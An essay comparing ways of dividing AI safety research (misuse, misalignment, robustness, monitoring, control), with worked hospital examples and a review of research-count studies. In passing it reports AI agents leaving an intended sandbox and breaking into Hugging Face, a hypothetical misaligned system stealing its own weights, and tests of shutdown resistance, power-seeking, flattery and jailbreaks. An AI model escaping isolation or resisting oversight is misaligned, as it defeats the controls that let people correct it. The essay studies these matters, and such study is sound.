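Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also divides risks by cause, but mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intentions. In misuse, the user has them, and in misalignment, the system does, in the broad sense explained in the section on alignment. In a mistake, nobody does. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

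Intent matters to DeepMind because it affects which defences work. Ordinary testing helps a lot against mistakes, such as an agent mismanaging a transmission line, because no one is searching for the agent's weak points. A malicious user does search for them, and may put more effort into it than DeepMind's testers can. DeepMind therefore gives its testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

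DeepMind says the four areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and leave things out. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The agent that paid the forged invoice made a mistake by DeepMind's definition, because it didn't know it was paying a fraudster. But DeepMind's confidence about handling mistakes depends on there being no adversary, and here there was one. The payment wasn't misuse, since the fraudster was not the agent's user. A hospital that treated the case as a mistake and tested its agent only on ordinary invoices could still pay the next forged one.

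DeepMind separately divides defences into those in the model and those in the system around it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a defence in the model. Monitoring and access restrictions are defences around it. When used against misalignment, they guard against the model itself, much as a company's security staff would guard against an employee they don't trust. Where a defence sits is a different question from what causes the harm, so we can classify defences by both.

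| Cause | Defence in the model | Defence around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: a pharmacist orders extra morphine to sell | Train the agent to refuse orders far above a ward's normal use | Require a second signature for opioids |
| Misalignment: the agent omits the antivenom to save money | Correct the reward | Have a pharmacist check each order |
| Mistake: a stock record wrongly shows antivenom on the shelf | Train the agent to query doubtful records | Count the shelves every week |
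| Structural: agents at fifty hospitals stock up at the first sign of a shortage, and so cause one | Little that one hospital can do alone | A limit that all fifty hospitals accept |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by 29 national governments, gives a similar but shorter list of causes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and loss of control, so an agent that misreads an invoice falls under the same heading as one that escapes its overseers, and the list does not separate robustness from alignment. The report covers defences in separate chapters, including one on technical safeguards and monitoring and another on societal resilience.

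The report's "systemic risks" heading covers different topics in different editions. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the 2025 edition, it then included the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. In the 2026 edition it has two sections, on the labour market and on human autonomy. The response also objects to the report's technical approach. The 2025 edition found that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* argues that this is unsurprising, since such methods typically aren't meant to deal with the context in which people use a system. This is a fair warning about any list of causes drawn up by engineers, but it concerns what they look for rather than the practice of sorting by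 cause.

### Alignment with robustness inside it

A third approach is to list the properties that a safe system should have. CSET did this in a 2021 series of introductory briefs, which kept robustness, assurance and specification from Ortega and Maini's 2018 post. Robustness and specification mean much the same as before, but CSET narrowed assurance to establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. The 2018 version also covered enforcement, which could include an off switch. CSET's three headings fit together better than the originals because each now names a property of the system, but none of them covers the off switch.

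In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) present four properties as aims of alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. This makes robustness part of alignment, whereas the popular list treats it as a separate category. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, contrasts this arrangement with one that treats robustness and monitoring as safety problems beyond alignment.

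There is a good argument for counting robustness as part of alignment. Ji and colleagues want systems to behave in line with human intentions and values, and a system that does so only in familiar conditions has not achieved this. However, the same argument could extend alignment to cover nearly everything, because almost any failure is unintended. Ji and colleagues limit the argument in two ways. They accept that misuse and negligence cause harm that misalignment doesn't explain, and their chapter on distribution shift is about whether a system remains aligned in new conditions, not whether it keeps its abilities.

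That second limit separates two cases that the popular list groups under robustness. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin falls within the chapter because it kept its skill but pursued something else, while an agent that merely gets stuck when somebody turns its view upside down does not. The hospital's payment of the forged invoice also seems to fall outside, since the agent failed to recognise a forgery and its goal had not changed.

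Ji and colleagues divide the work itself by stage. "Forward alignment" is training, which they split into learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. "Backward alignment" consists of assurance and governance, which check the trained system, regulate its use and revise the requirements for the next round of training. Ji and colleagues warn that the four aims and the four areas of work don't correspond one to one. Robustness, for example, depends on work in two areas. Learning under distribution shift includes adversarial training, which prepares a system for hostile inputs, and assurance includes red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its faults.

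### Before and after release

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the field mainly by stage. Its three areas are assessing risks, developing a trustworthy system, and controlling the system once it is in use. The second area follows the usual engineering steps of specifying what is wanted, building it and verifying the result.

Dividing AI safety into stages is attractive because it shows people when to act, but the line between development and control depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a chatbot to block questions about biological weapons. The filter is a control if the system is the language model alone, but building it is part of development if the system includes the filter. The 2025 document uses this example to explain why its areas overlap. The area numbers in the caption don't match the document's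 definitions, which is probably a mistake.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues had moved several topics. The 2025 edition placed the question of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer under development, as part of interpretability. The 2026 edition placed it under control, presumably because companies had begun to use that reasoning to monitor running models. Containment was part of control in 2025, but the 2026 edition discusses sandboxing under development, among ways to avoid hazardous capabilities. Efforts to track AI systems across society moved from control to the new area of societal resilience. Each move is defensible, but if a reader compared the amount of work under "control" in the two editions, some of any difference would come from how the editors sorted the topics.

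The topic of shutdown also moved. The 2025 edition had an entry on off switches in its control category, which included practical difficulties unrelated to an agent's motives. A system may run on many computers at once, and if someone switches off a self-driving car at speed, something else has to take over the driving. The 2026 edition has no such entry, and studies of whether models resist shutdown now appear under risk assessment. A companion report on AI agents includes interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing their risks.

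### Three topics in eight divisions

The next table shows where interpretability, resistance to jailbreaks and shutdown fall in each of these schemes. "Probably" marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions or headings rather than stated explicitly.

| Division | Sorts mainly by | Interpretability | Resistance to jailbreaks | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular list | No single principle | Monitoring or alignment, depending on its use | Robustness | Capability control for the switch, alignment for the agent's willingness to accept it |
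| Amodei and colleagues | Cause | No group | No group, since an attack is not an accident | Wrong objective, under side effects |
| CSET | Property | Assurance | Probably robustness | No group |
| Ji and colleagues | Property, then stage | An aim of alignment, and also a method of assurance | Robustness, through both training and testing | Probably controllability |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Cause, then place of defence | An aid to other defences | Misuse, in the model | Probably misalignment, around the model |
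| *The Singapore Consensus* of 2025 | Stage | Development | Development | Control |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Stage | Development | Development | Risk assessment, for tests of resistance |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Cause, with separate chapters on defences | Probably technical safeguards | Probably malicious use | Probably malfunctions, under loss of control |

Most people would classify resistance to jailbreaks as robustness, but DeepMind puts it under misuse because a jailbreak usually involves a user who wants something harmful. Both classifications are right, because in a jailbreak a person exploits a chatbot's lack of robustness.

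Interpretability doesn't fit naturally in a list of causes, because a model being hard to interpret doesn't by itself harm anyone. DeepMind therefore treats it as an aid that strengthens other defences. Amodei and colleagues discussed shutdown alongside faulty objectives because they were considering how an agent responds to the switch, whereas the engineers' problem of the moving car concerns the switch itself.

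### What the popular list mixes

The rival schemes divide the field by four principles: the cause of harm, the properties of the system, the stage of its life cycle, and the point where people intervene. The popular list draws on more than one of these. Alignment and robustness are properties of a system, monitoring is something people do to get information, and capability control is a way of intervening, whatever the source of the danger.

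This explains some of the disputes in earlier sections, such as whether training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is alignment or capability control. The answer depends on whether we classify by the chatbot's properties or by the safeguard's purpose, so more facts about the chatbot would not settle it. The gridworlds test, which checks whether the reward matched what the designers wanted, worked as well as it did because it classified failures only by their cause.

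Mixing principles also makes it hard to check a list for gaps. Sorting safeguards by whether they are used before or after release, or by whether they are inside or outside the model, gives every safeguard a place, even if some are hard to assign. The list of alignment, robustness, monitoring and capability control has no such guarantee, and it leaves out incident response and the security of the hospital's mail server.

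Mixing results with activities also makes budgets harder to plan. A manager who asks whether to spend the next $50,000 on robustness or on monitoring is comparing a result with an activity. A hospital can buy more monitoring by paying someone to read an AI agent's log on Mondays as well as Fridays, but it can't buy robustness directly. It can only pay for training or testing that may make the agent more robust, and some of that testing is monitoring.

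But a division that follows one principle isn't automatically more useful. Amodei and colleagues classified problems only by cause, so their scheme has no category for the hospital's unread log. The popular list covers it under monitoring. The table above, which classifies problems by both cause and defence, also covers the log and keeps the two principles separate, though it is longer and harder to remember than a list of four terms.

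### Counting the research

Measuring how much research goes into each part of AI safety requires first choosing how to divide the field. *Brainrot* (2026) found about 600 AI safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. The conferences also grew, so safety's share of all their papers rose only from about 9% to about 12%. If the share had stayed at 9%, there would still have been roughly 1,500 safety papers in 2025, so about 900 of the 1,400 extra papers reflect the general growth of AI research.

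The largest category in that study was "information hazards", broadly the dangers of what a model may reveal. The popular list of four subfields has no equivalent. A paper on keeping a model from disclosing private data might belong to robustness if an attacker tries to extract the data, to capability control if developers remove the data before training, or to monitoring if a program checks the model's output. Converting the study's count into the four subfields would require going back to the papers.

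The choice of conferences also affects how large a topic appears. *Whose Safety?*, a mapping study from November 2026, covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It measures how much of this work concerns safety or ethics, and which topics and methods appear in the safety papers. Machine-learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers, language-processing conferences 21.1%, and conferences on ethics and society 2.5%. Even if all the papers in that last group were about the same danger to society, they would make up only 2.5% of the total, so a small share for such topics partly reflects the choice of conferences.

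Even the border between safety and its neighbours can depend on a word list. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a filter built on 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which its makers compiled by hand from surveys of the two fields. A language model then checked the papers that matched, and 6,442 remained. Each received a score:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

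A paper that scored 1 counted as "pure" safety, one that scored 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. A paper with nine safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.9, so it counts as mixed, as does a paper with one safety match and nine ethics matches. If the list had not included the one ethics term that the first paper matched, that paper would have counted as pure safety.

A hypothetical set of 100 papers can illustrate how much the choice of categories alone matters: 40 are on resistance to jailbreaks, 30 on interpretability, 20 on reward hacking and 10 on off switches.

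| Division | Count |
|---|---|
| Popular list, with interpretability under alignment | Alignment 50, robustness 40, capability control 10, monitoring 0 |
| Popular list, with interpretability under monitoring | Robustness 40, monitoring 30, alignment 20, capability control 10 |
| Ji and colleagues | Alignment 100 |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Misuse 40, misalignment 30, no single risk 30 |
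| *The Singapore Consensus* of 2025 | Development 90, control 10 |

Alignment's share of the same papers is 20%, 50% or 100%, depending on how they are sorted. Monitoring's share can be 0% or 30% without any miscounting. A claim that the field neglects one subfield therefore means little unless it comes with the rules for sorting.

The number of papers is also a poor guide to spending. A short theoretical paper counts the same as one that took a large team a year. Companies can spend a great deal on monitoring and restricting their own models without publishing anything at a conference, so paper counts probably understate both activities. For example, they would not reflect the computing power that OpenAI uses for its new monitoring.

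## Where AI safety itself begins and ends

Any count of AI safety research depends on an earlier decision about which papers qualify. People disagree about which harms the field should include, whether a model can be safe by itself, and whether making a model safer differs from making it better. The answers also affect what the four subfields have to cover.

### Which harms count

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. They expect most researchers to agree with it when asked, but think that many use "AI safety" more narrowly in practice. The online encyclopedia's article on AI safety illustrates this difference by defining the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful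 consequences, then adding that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose two narrower views. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. One example they give is the 2021 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which emphasizes long-term risks and extreme events. On the Engineering Conception, research belongs to AI safety only if it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

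They ask which concept would best explain what the field's central projects have in common. Defining the field by catastrophic risk explains this poorly, because much of the technical work is the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training data contained both, and researchers can use the same methods to test its resistance to requests for either. The Engineering Conception would exclude Bostrom's argument about why an AI might seek power, and proposals to license large models, since neither uses engineering methods.

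They also ask which concept would reduce harm the most, and imagine three research communities. One chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another first rules out projects on present or lesser harms, and the third rules out projects that don't use engineering methods. Ruling out projects in advance can only remove opportunities to prevent harm, so the first community should prevent the most.

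That conclusion depends on the first community being able to compare very different projects. Suppose it has to choose between an audit of medical software that would save 200 lives and a project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people.

expected lives saved by the second project = 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000

The second project looks five times better, but if its real chance of success is one in a hundred million, it saves only 10 lives on average. Nobody can reliably tell such small chances apart. A community that reserves part of its budget for catastrophes at least doesn't have to base its whole budget on that estimate.

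Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a related worry, that research on catastrophes would lose out under their definition. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and could still earn priority on its merits, though they suspect it wouldn't. They wrote this in May 2025, fourteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in supports their claim that the two kinds of risk are continuous, because autonomous agents caused present harm that wasn't catastrophic.

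Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, which describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed safety papers, recommends emphasizing risks that people can already measure and reduce while still considering unlikely catastrophes. This differs from choosing priorities by expected benefit, because a serious danger can be hard to measure.

### Bias, misuse and institutions

Suppose the hospital's drug-ordering agent learned from ten years of orders in which staff had always ordered too little medicine for sickle-cell disease. The agent would do the same. Most people with this disease in the United States are Black, so the shortage would mainly affect Black patients. Under the Safety Conception, studying this problem is AI safety research. It also fits the popular list fairly well, because correcting the examples the agent learned from is alignment, and checking which patients most often go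 without their drugs is monitoring.

Misuse is also included, such as when a pharmacist has the agent order extra morphine for him to sell. CSET's definition arguably leaves this case out, because it concerns unintended behaviour. If misuse counts, the capability control in the popular list is needed to restrain users as well as to contain a system with bad aims. Here, that could mean requiring a second signature on opioid orders, because an agent aligned with the pharmacist would not restrain him.

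Research on institutions fits the four subfields less well. Under the wider definition, research on how to design a law requiring a licence to sell drug-ordering agents would count as AI safety, because the law would aim to reduce harm from AI. None of the four subfields includes such research. Under that definition, alignment, robustness, monitoring and capability control are therefore parts of the field's technical side, not a division of the whole field.

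The Safety Conception excludes some moral questions about AI. One is whether a hospital has the right to let a program decide who receives a scarce drug. This is a question about legitimate power, and it remains even if the program decides well. A patient may also deserve an explanation of the decision, even if giving one prevents no future harm. Research on using AI to improve political representation is excluded too, because it aims at providing a benefit rather than preventing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety research generally assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that people can tell when it has happened. Work that questions either assumption often falls outside AI safety.

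They want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophes to publish in the same places, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### An ordinary email

A dispute about misuse leads to a more basic one, over whether a model is the right thing to call safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that it usually isn't. Their argument has these steps:

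1. Whether a model's output does harm depends largely on how and where somebody uses it.
2. The model often can't see that context, and a malicious user can hide it.
3. A model that can't tell harmful uses from innocent ones must either help with both or refuse both.
4. Therefore, the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Their leading example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which is never in the input to the model that wrote the email.

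Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to write an email requesting an update to a supplier's bank details. Ten of them are fraudsters, but all the requests read alike. If the model refuses 90% of such requests, it turns away 9 fraudsters and 891 honest people.

The same difficulty arises with biological weapons, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard part is the laboratory work. Most questions about that work concern biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helped a terrorist would mean making it refuse to help any bioengineer. A model that only stated facts would not stop disinformation either. They cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did. A propagandist could ask for an accurate summary of the news and add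 the misleading context himself.

They limit these claims mainly to misuse, and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. The essay first listed intimate images made without a person's consent as another exception, but they corrected it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented, so the example supports their rule.

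Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements don't help to choose between them. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing and aligning models has some use.

The second premise has become weaker since 2024. A chatbot that writes one email has very little evidence of the fraud, but an agent that carries out the whole fraud has much more, because it also builds the false web page and collects the passwords. A careful fraudster could still split the job among several agents so that each part looks innocent.

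### Safe under which conditions

Heidy Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion from systems engineering. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf criticised developers for treating intended behaviour as safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) add in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that engineers use "safety" to mean preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. Safety in this sense concerns the harm that arises while a system tries to do its job, whatever the job is.

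To assess that harm, an engineer needs to know the conditions of use. In a thread about her earlier paper, Khlaaf recommends defining an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system should work properly. The hospital might state that its agent orders only listed drugs, from approved suppliers, while a pharmacist is on duty. Assessors could then look for dangers within those limits. Without such limits, she argues, a model has too many possible uses and risks for anyone to assess.

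The engineer also needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West take their example from Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people, comparable to the ordinary risks that people accept in daily life. AI companies seldom publish anything comparable. OpenAI did report how often GPT-6 Astra refused cyber requests, but getting from there to a number of deaths would take a calculation like this:

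deaths a year = harmful requests answered × chance that an answer leads to an attack × deaths per attack

The refusal rate helps with only the first term. The others depend on who is asking and how well the potential victims have protected themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that AI companies are choosing the acceptable level of risk for everyone else. They argue that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk and public institutions should decide how much is acceptable.

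Other safety engineers share the emphasis on conditions of use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should have shifted the other way. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) ties every safety case to a given context. Feakins and colleagues criticise what they call "alignment safety cases" for departing from established safety engineering methods.

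However, stating a system's operating conditions protects people only if the system stays within them. OpenAI had intended the agents in its ExploitGym test to operate in isolation, but they left that isolation. Whether an agent will respect its limits when it could get around them is a question about alignment, so alignment is part of the evidence that a system is safe in Khlaaf's own sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise a related objection to the Engineering Conception, writing that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

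### What each subfield can do about context

The best reply to the argument from context is monitoring, and Narayanan and Kapoor make this reply themselves. A company that runs its own model can review all of an account's requests together, perhaps hundreds of them, instead of judging each one alone. If one account asks for the same bank-details email in the names of 60 hospitals, the pattern reveals the fraud. Investigators can also work backwards from a past attack. Narayanan and Kapoor call this far easier than building safety into the model, though they noted in 2024 that companies had published little evidence of how well it worked. Developers can't review requests this way once they have released a model's weights.

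Capability control can avoid the question of what a user intends. OpenAI checks the identity of security professionals, which the wording of a request can't establish, before giving them fuller access to Astra's cyber abilities. A system can also restrict its outputs. An engineer's blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, describes a hypothetical program that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The program can't do much damage, however intelligent the model inside it is. An agent with an email account and a budget can act in far more ways, so its owners can't get the same assurance as easily. Filtering a subject out of the training data ignores context altogether, so it denies honest biologists the same help it denies terrorists.

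The definition of robustness already includes the context, because the changes that a worst-case loss covers should come from the setting where people will use the system. Calling a model "robust" without saying against what leaves the claim incomplete.

Alignment helps least in the phishing case. An assistant aligned with the fraudster, in Christiano's sense, would try to write him a convincing email. If the assistant were trained to ask what the email is for, the fraudster could lie. Alignment matters more when the danger comes from the system's own aims, because an agent that has learned to cheat may do so even when working for honest customers.

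The argument from context is therefore strongest against relying on a model's training to prevent misuse. It is a good reason to keep monitoring and capability control as separate subfields, since both can use information the model never receives.

### The missing subfield

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses. These defences belong to none of the four subfields. In the 2021 scheme, they could go under systemic safety, the area the popular list lacks.

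Alignment, robustness, monitoring and capability control all concern what the developers or owners of an AI system should do to it. Systemic safety can start from the people at risk, so leaving it out neglects more than one mail server. A hospital might apply the other four perfectly to its own agent and never consider that a fraudster is using another company's chatbot to write to its accounts department.

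Restoring systemic safety would again make the field's scope unclear. Suppose an engineer built a mail filter in 2004 to catch fraud written by people, and another engineer adjusts it in 2026 because fraudsters now use chatbots. By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test, the adjustment is AI safety work and the original filter was not, though the two programs may be almost identical. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead ask whether the filter uses machine learning. Neither distinction matters to a hospital that uses the filter, but a funder who wants to support AI safety needs a boundary because it can't pay for all of computer security.

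Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more useful limit, marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. They and their collaborators judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. A funder could support outside defences in proportion to the added danger. Such judgements need regular revision. Two years later, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, though Astra is not an open model.

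### Seat belts and bridges

Another boundary separates safety research from capability research, which aims to make AI systems better at what they do. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on safe and robust AI, said in an interview that he saw little difference between the two (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*).

Developers train a model on examples that describe only part of what they want, and hope it will behave sensibly in other cases. For Kohli, whether it does is the central question of machine learning, and robustness is the same question. On this view, a network that labels photographs accurately but calls a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture hasn't fully learned to label photographs.

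He also rejects the idea that safety is a tax on useful work, and compares it to a seat belt on a drive around the world. Suppose the chance of a serious crash is 1 in 100,000 for each kilometre. On a one-kilometre trip, the belt hardly matters. Over 40,000 kilometres,

chance of at least one crash = 1 − 0.99999^40,000 ≈ 33%

so a driver who wants to finish should wear it. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that builders don't hire separate engineers to stop a bridge from falling down, because standing up is part of being a bridge. Kohli agreed.

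Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the work on goal misgeneralisation, liked Kohli's comparison with ordinary software but doubted that it went far enough. In the Alignment Newsletter, he pointed out that engineers can probably specify exactly what safe traffic lights must do, but nobody can do this for very advanced AI, whose mistakes could be at least as harmful. Kohli thought that specifying what people want would be harder than verifying that a system does it.

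Another weakness of the bridge comparison is that an AI system can harm the public while serving its owner well. A collapsed bridge is useless to its owner, so the owner's interests and public safety largely coincide. But a chatbot that helps a fraudster can still be excellent for paying customers, and the agent that bought up a region's antibiotics served its own hospital well. Better performance may make such harms worse, so Kohli's view is most convincing where a system harms people by failing at its job.

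### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety and capability are correlated. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety. Dan Hendrycks, first author of the 2021 scheme, contributed the idea for the study.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each test so that all of them had the same average and spread, and then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most:

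capability score = weight 1 × test 1 + weight 2 × test 2 + … + weight 12 × test 12

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings with a measure called Spearman's correlation. If there are n models and no ties, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

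Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. If the safety ranking were the exact reverse of the capability ranking, the correlation would be −100%.

For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. The first column below regroups their results, which they reported under their own headings.

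| Subfield | What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether people or an AI judge like the answers (two tests) | 62.1% and 78.7% |
| Alignment | Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Alignment | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Alignment | Not repeating the user's opinion to please them | −66.8% |
| Alignment, if bias counts | Lack of social bias (three tests) | −37.3% to 33.2% |
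| Robustness | Text questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks (three kinds) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Monitoring or alignment | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Monitoring or alignment | Hard questions used in research on scalable oversight (two tests) | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Monitoring | Calibration, measured alone | 20.1% |
| Capability control | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three tests) | −87.5% to −81.1% |

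The calibration figure compares models by accuracy on one knowledge test instead of the combined score. The study omits much of monitoring, including transparency, anomaly detection and backdoors, because these areas lacked well-established tests.

Kohli's view fits some rows and not others, even within one subfield. More capable models did better on the tricky text questions but tended to be easier to jailbreak. The strongly negative results for capability control follow almost by definition, since a model that knows more in general will usually know more about weapons. They show the size of the problem capability control has to address, but they don't measure how well its methods perform.

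Ren and colleagues conclude that "alignment" tests largely measure ability, and they call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research. Their data support the first claim for tests of whether people like a model's answers, which measure alignment by results. More capable models did worse on tests of flattery and power-seeking, which are closer to Christiano's question of what a system is trying to do. They noticed this difference between knowledge and tendencies, but warned against relying on it without measuring how each new test relates to ability.

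The choice of formula can also decide the result. A popular measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the measure in the table. In one simplified form it has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that are right among those given with the same confidence, and a lower score is better. A model that always says it is 99% sure and is right 99% of the time has a calibration error of zero, and so does one that always says 80% and is right 80% of the time, but the first scores about 0.01 and the second 0.16. A company could report the lower score as better calibration when its model had only become more accurate.

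One set of questions in a bias test gives the model enough information to work out the answer. The test's designers included these questions to check reading ability, and scores on them had a correlation of 76.8% with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported results on them as a measure of safety.

These correlations do not show that capability causes the safety results. Companies that can afford to train more capable models may also spend more on making them pleasant and careful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may have changed since. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused more of the requests designed to break its rules, contrary to the negative correlations for jailbreaks. Astra was also harder to monitor. Two models from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume the 2024 figures still hold.

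Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety as research whose goals are measurably separate from general capability. This conflicts with the Safety Conception. Suppose a team works to stop a medical chatbot from getting doses wrong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include this work because it aims to prevent harm. Ren and colleagues would exclude it if larger models made fewer such errors anyway. Under their definition, topics would also leave the field over time. For example, they suggest that the tricky text questions may have measured something distinct in earlier models, before general ability caught up.

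The correlation seems more useful for deciding what to fund than for deciding what to call safety. Companies already have commercial reasons to make their models more accurate, so a charity or government that pays for the same improvement may add little. Research on flattery or jailbreaks is less likely to happen as a by-product of that commercial work. But even as a guide to funding, the correlation would misjudge some projects. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outside testers build better tools for simulated attacks to warn defenders of what is coming, which is safety work even though it directly increases a dangerous ability.
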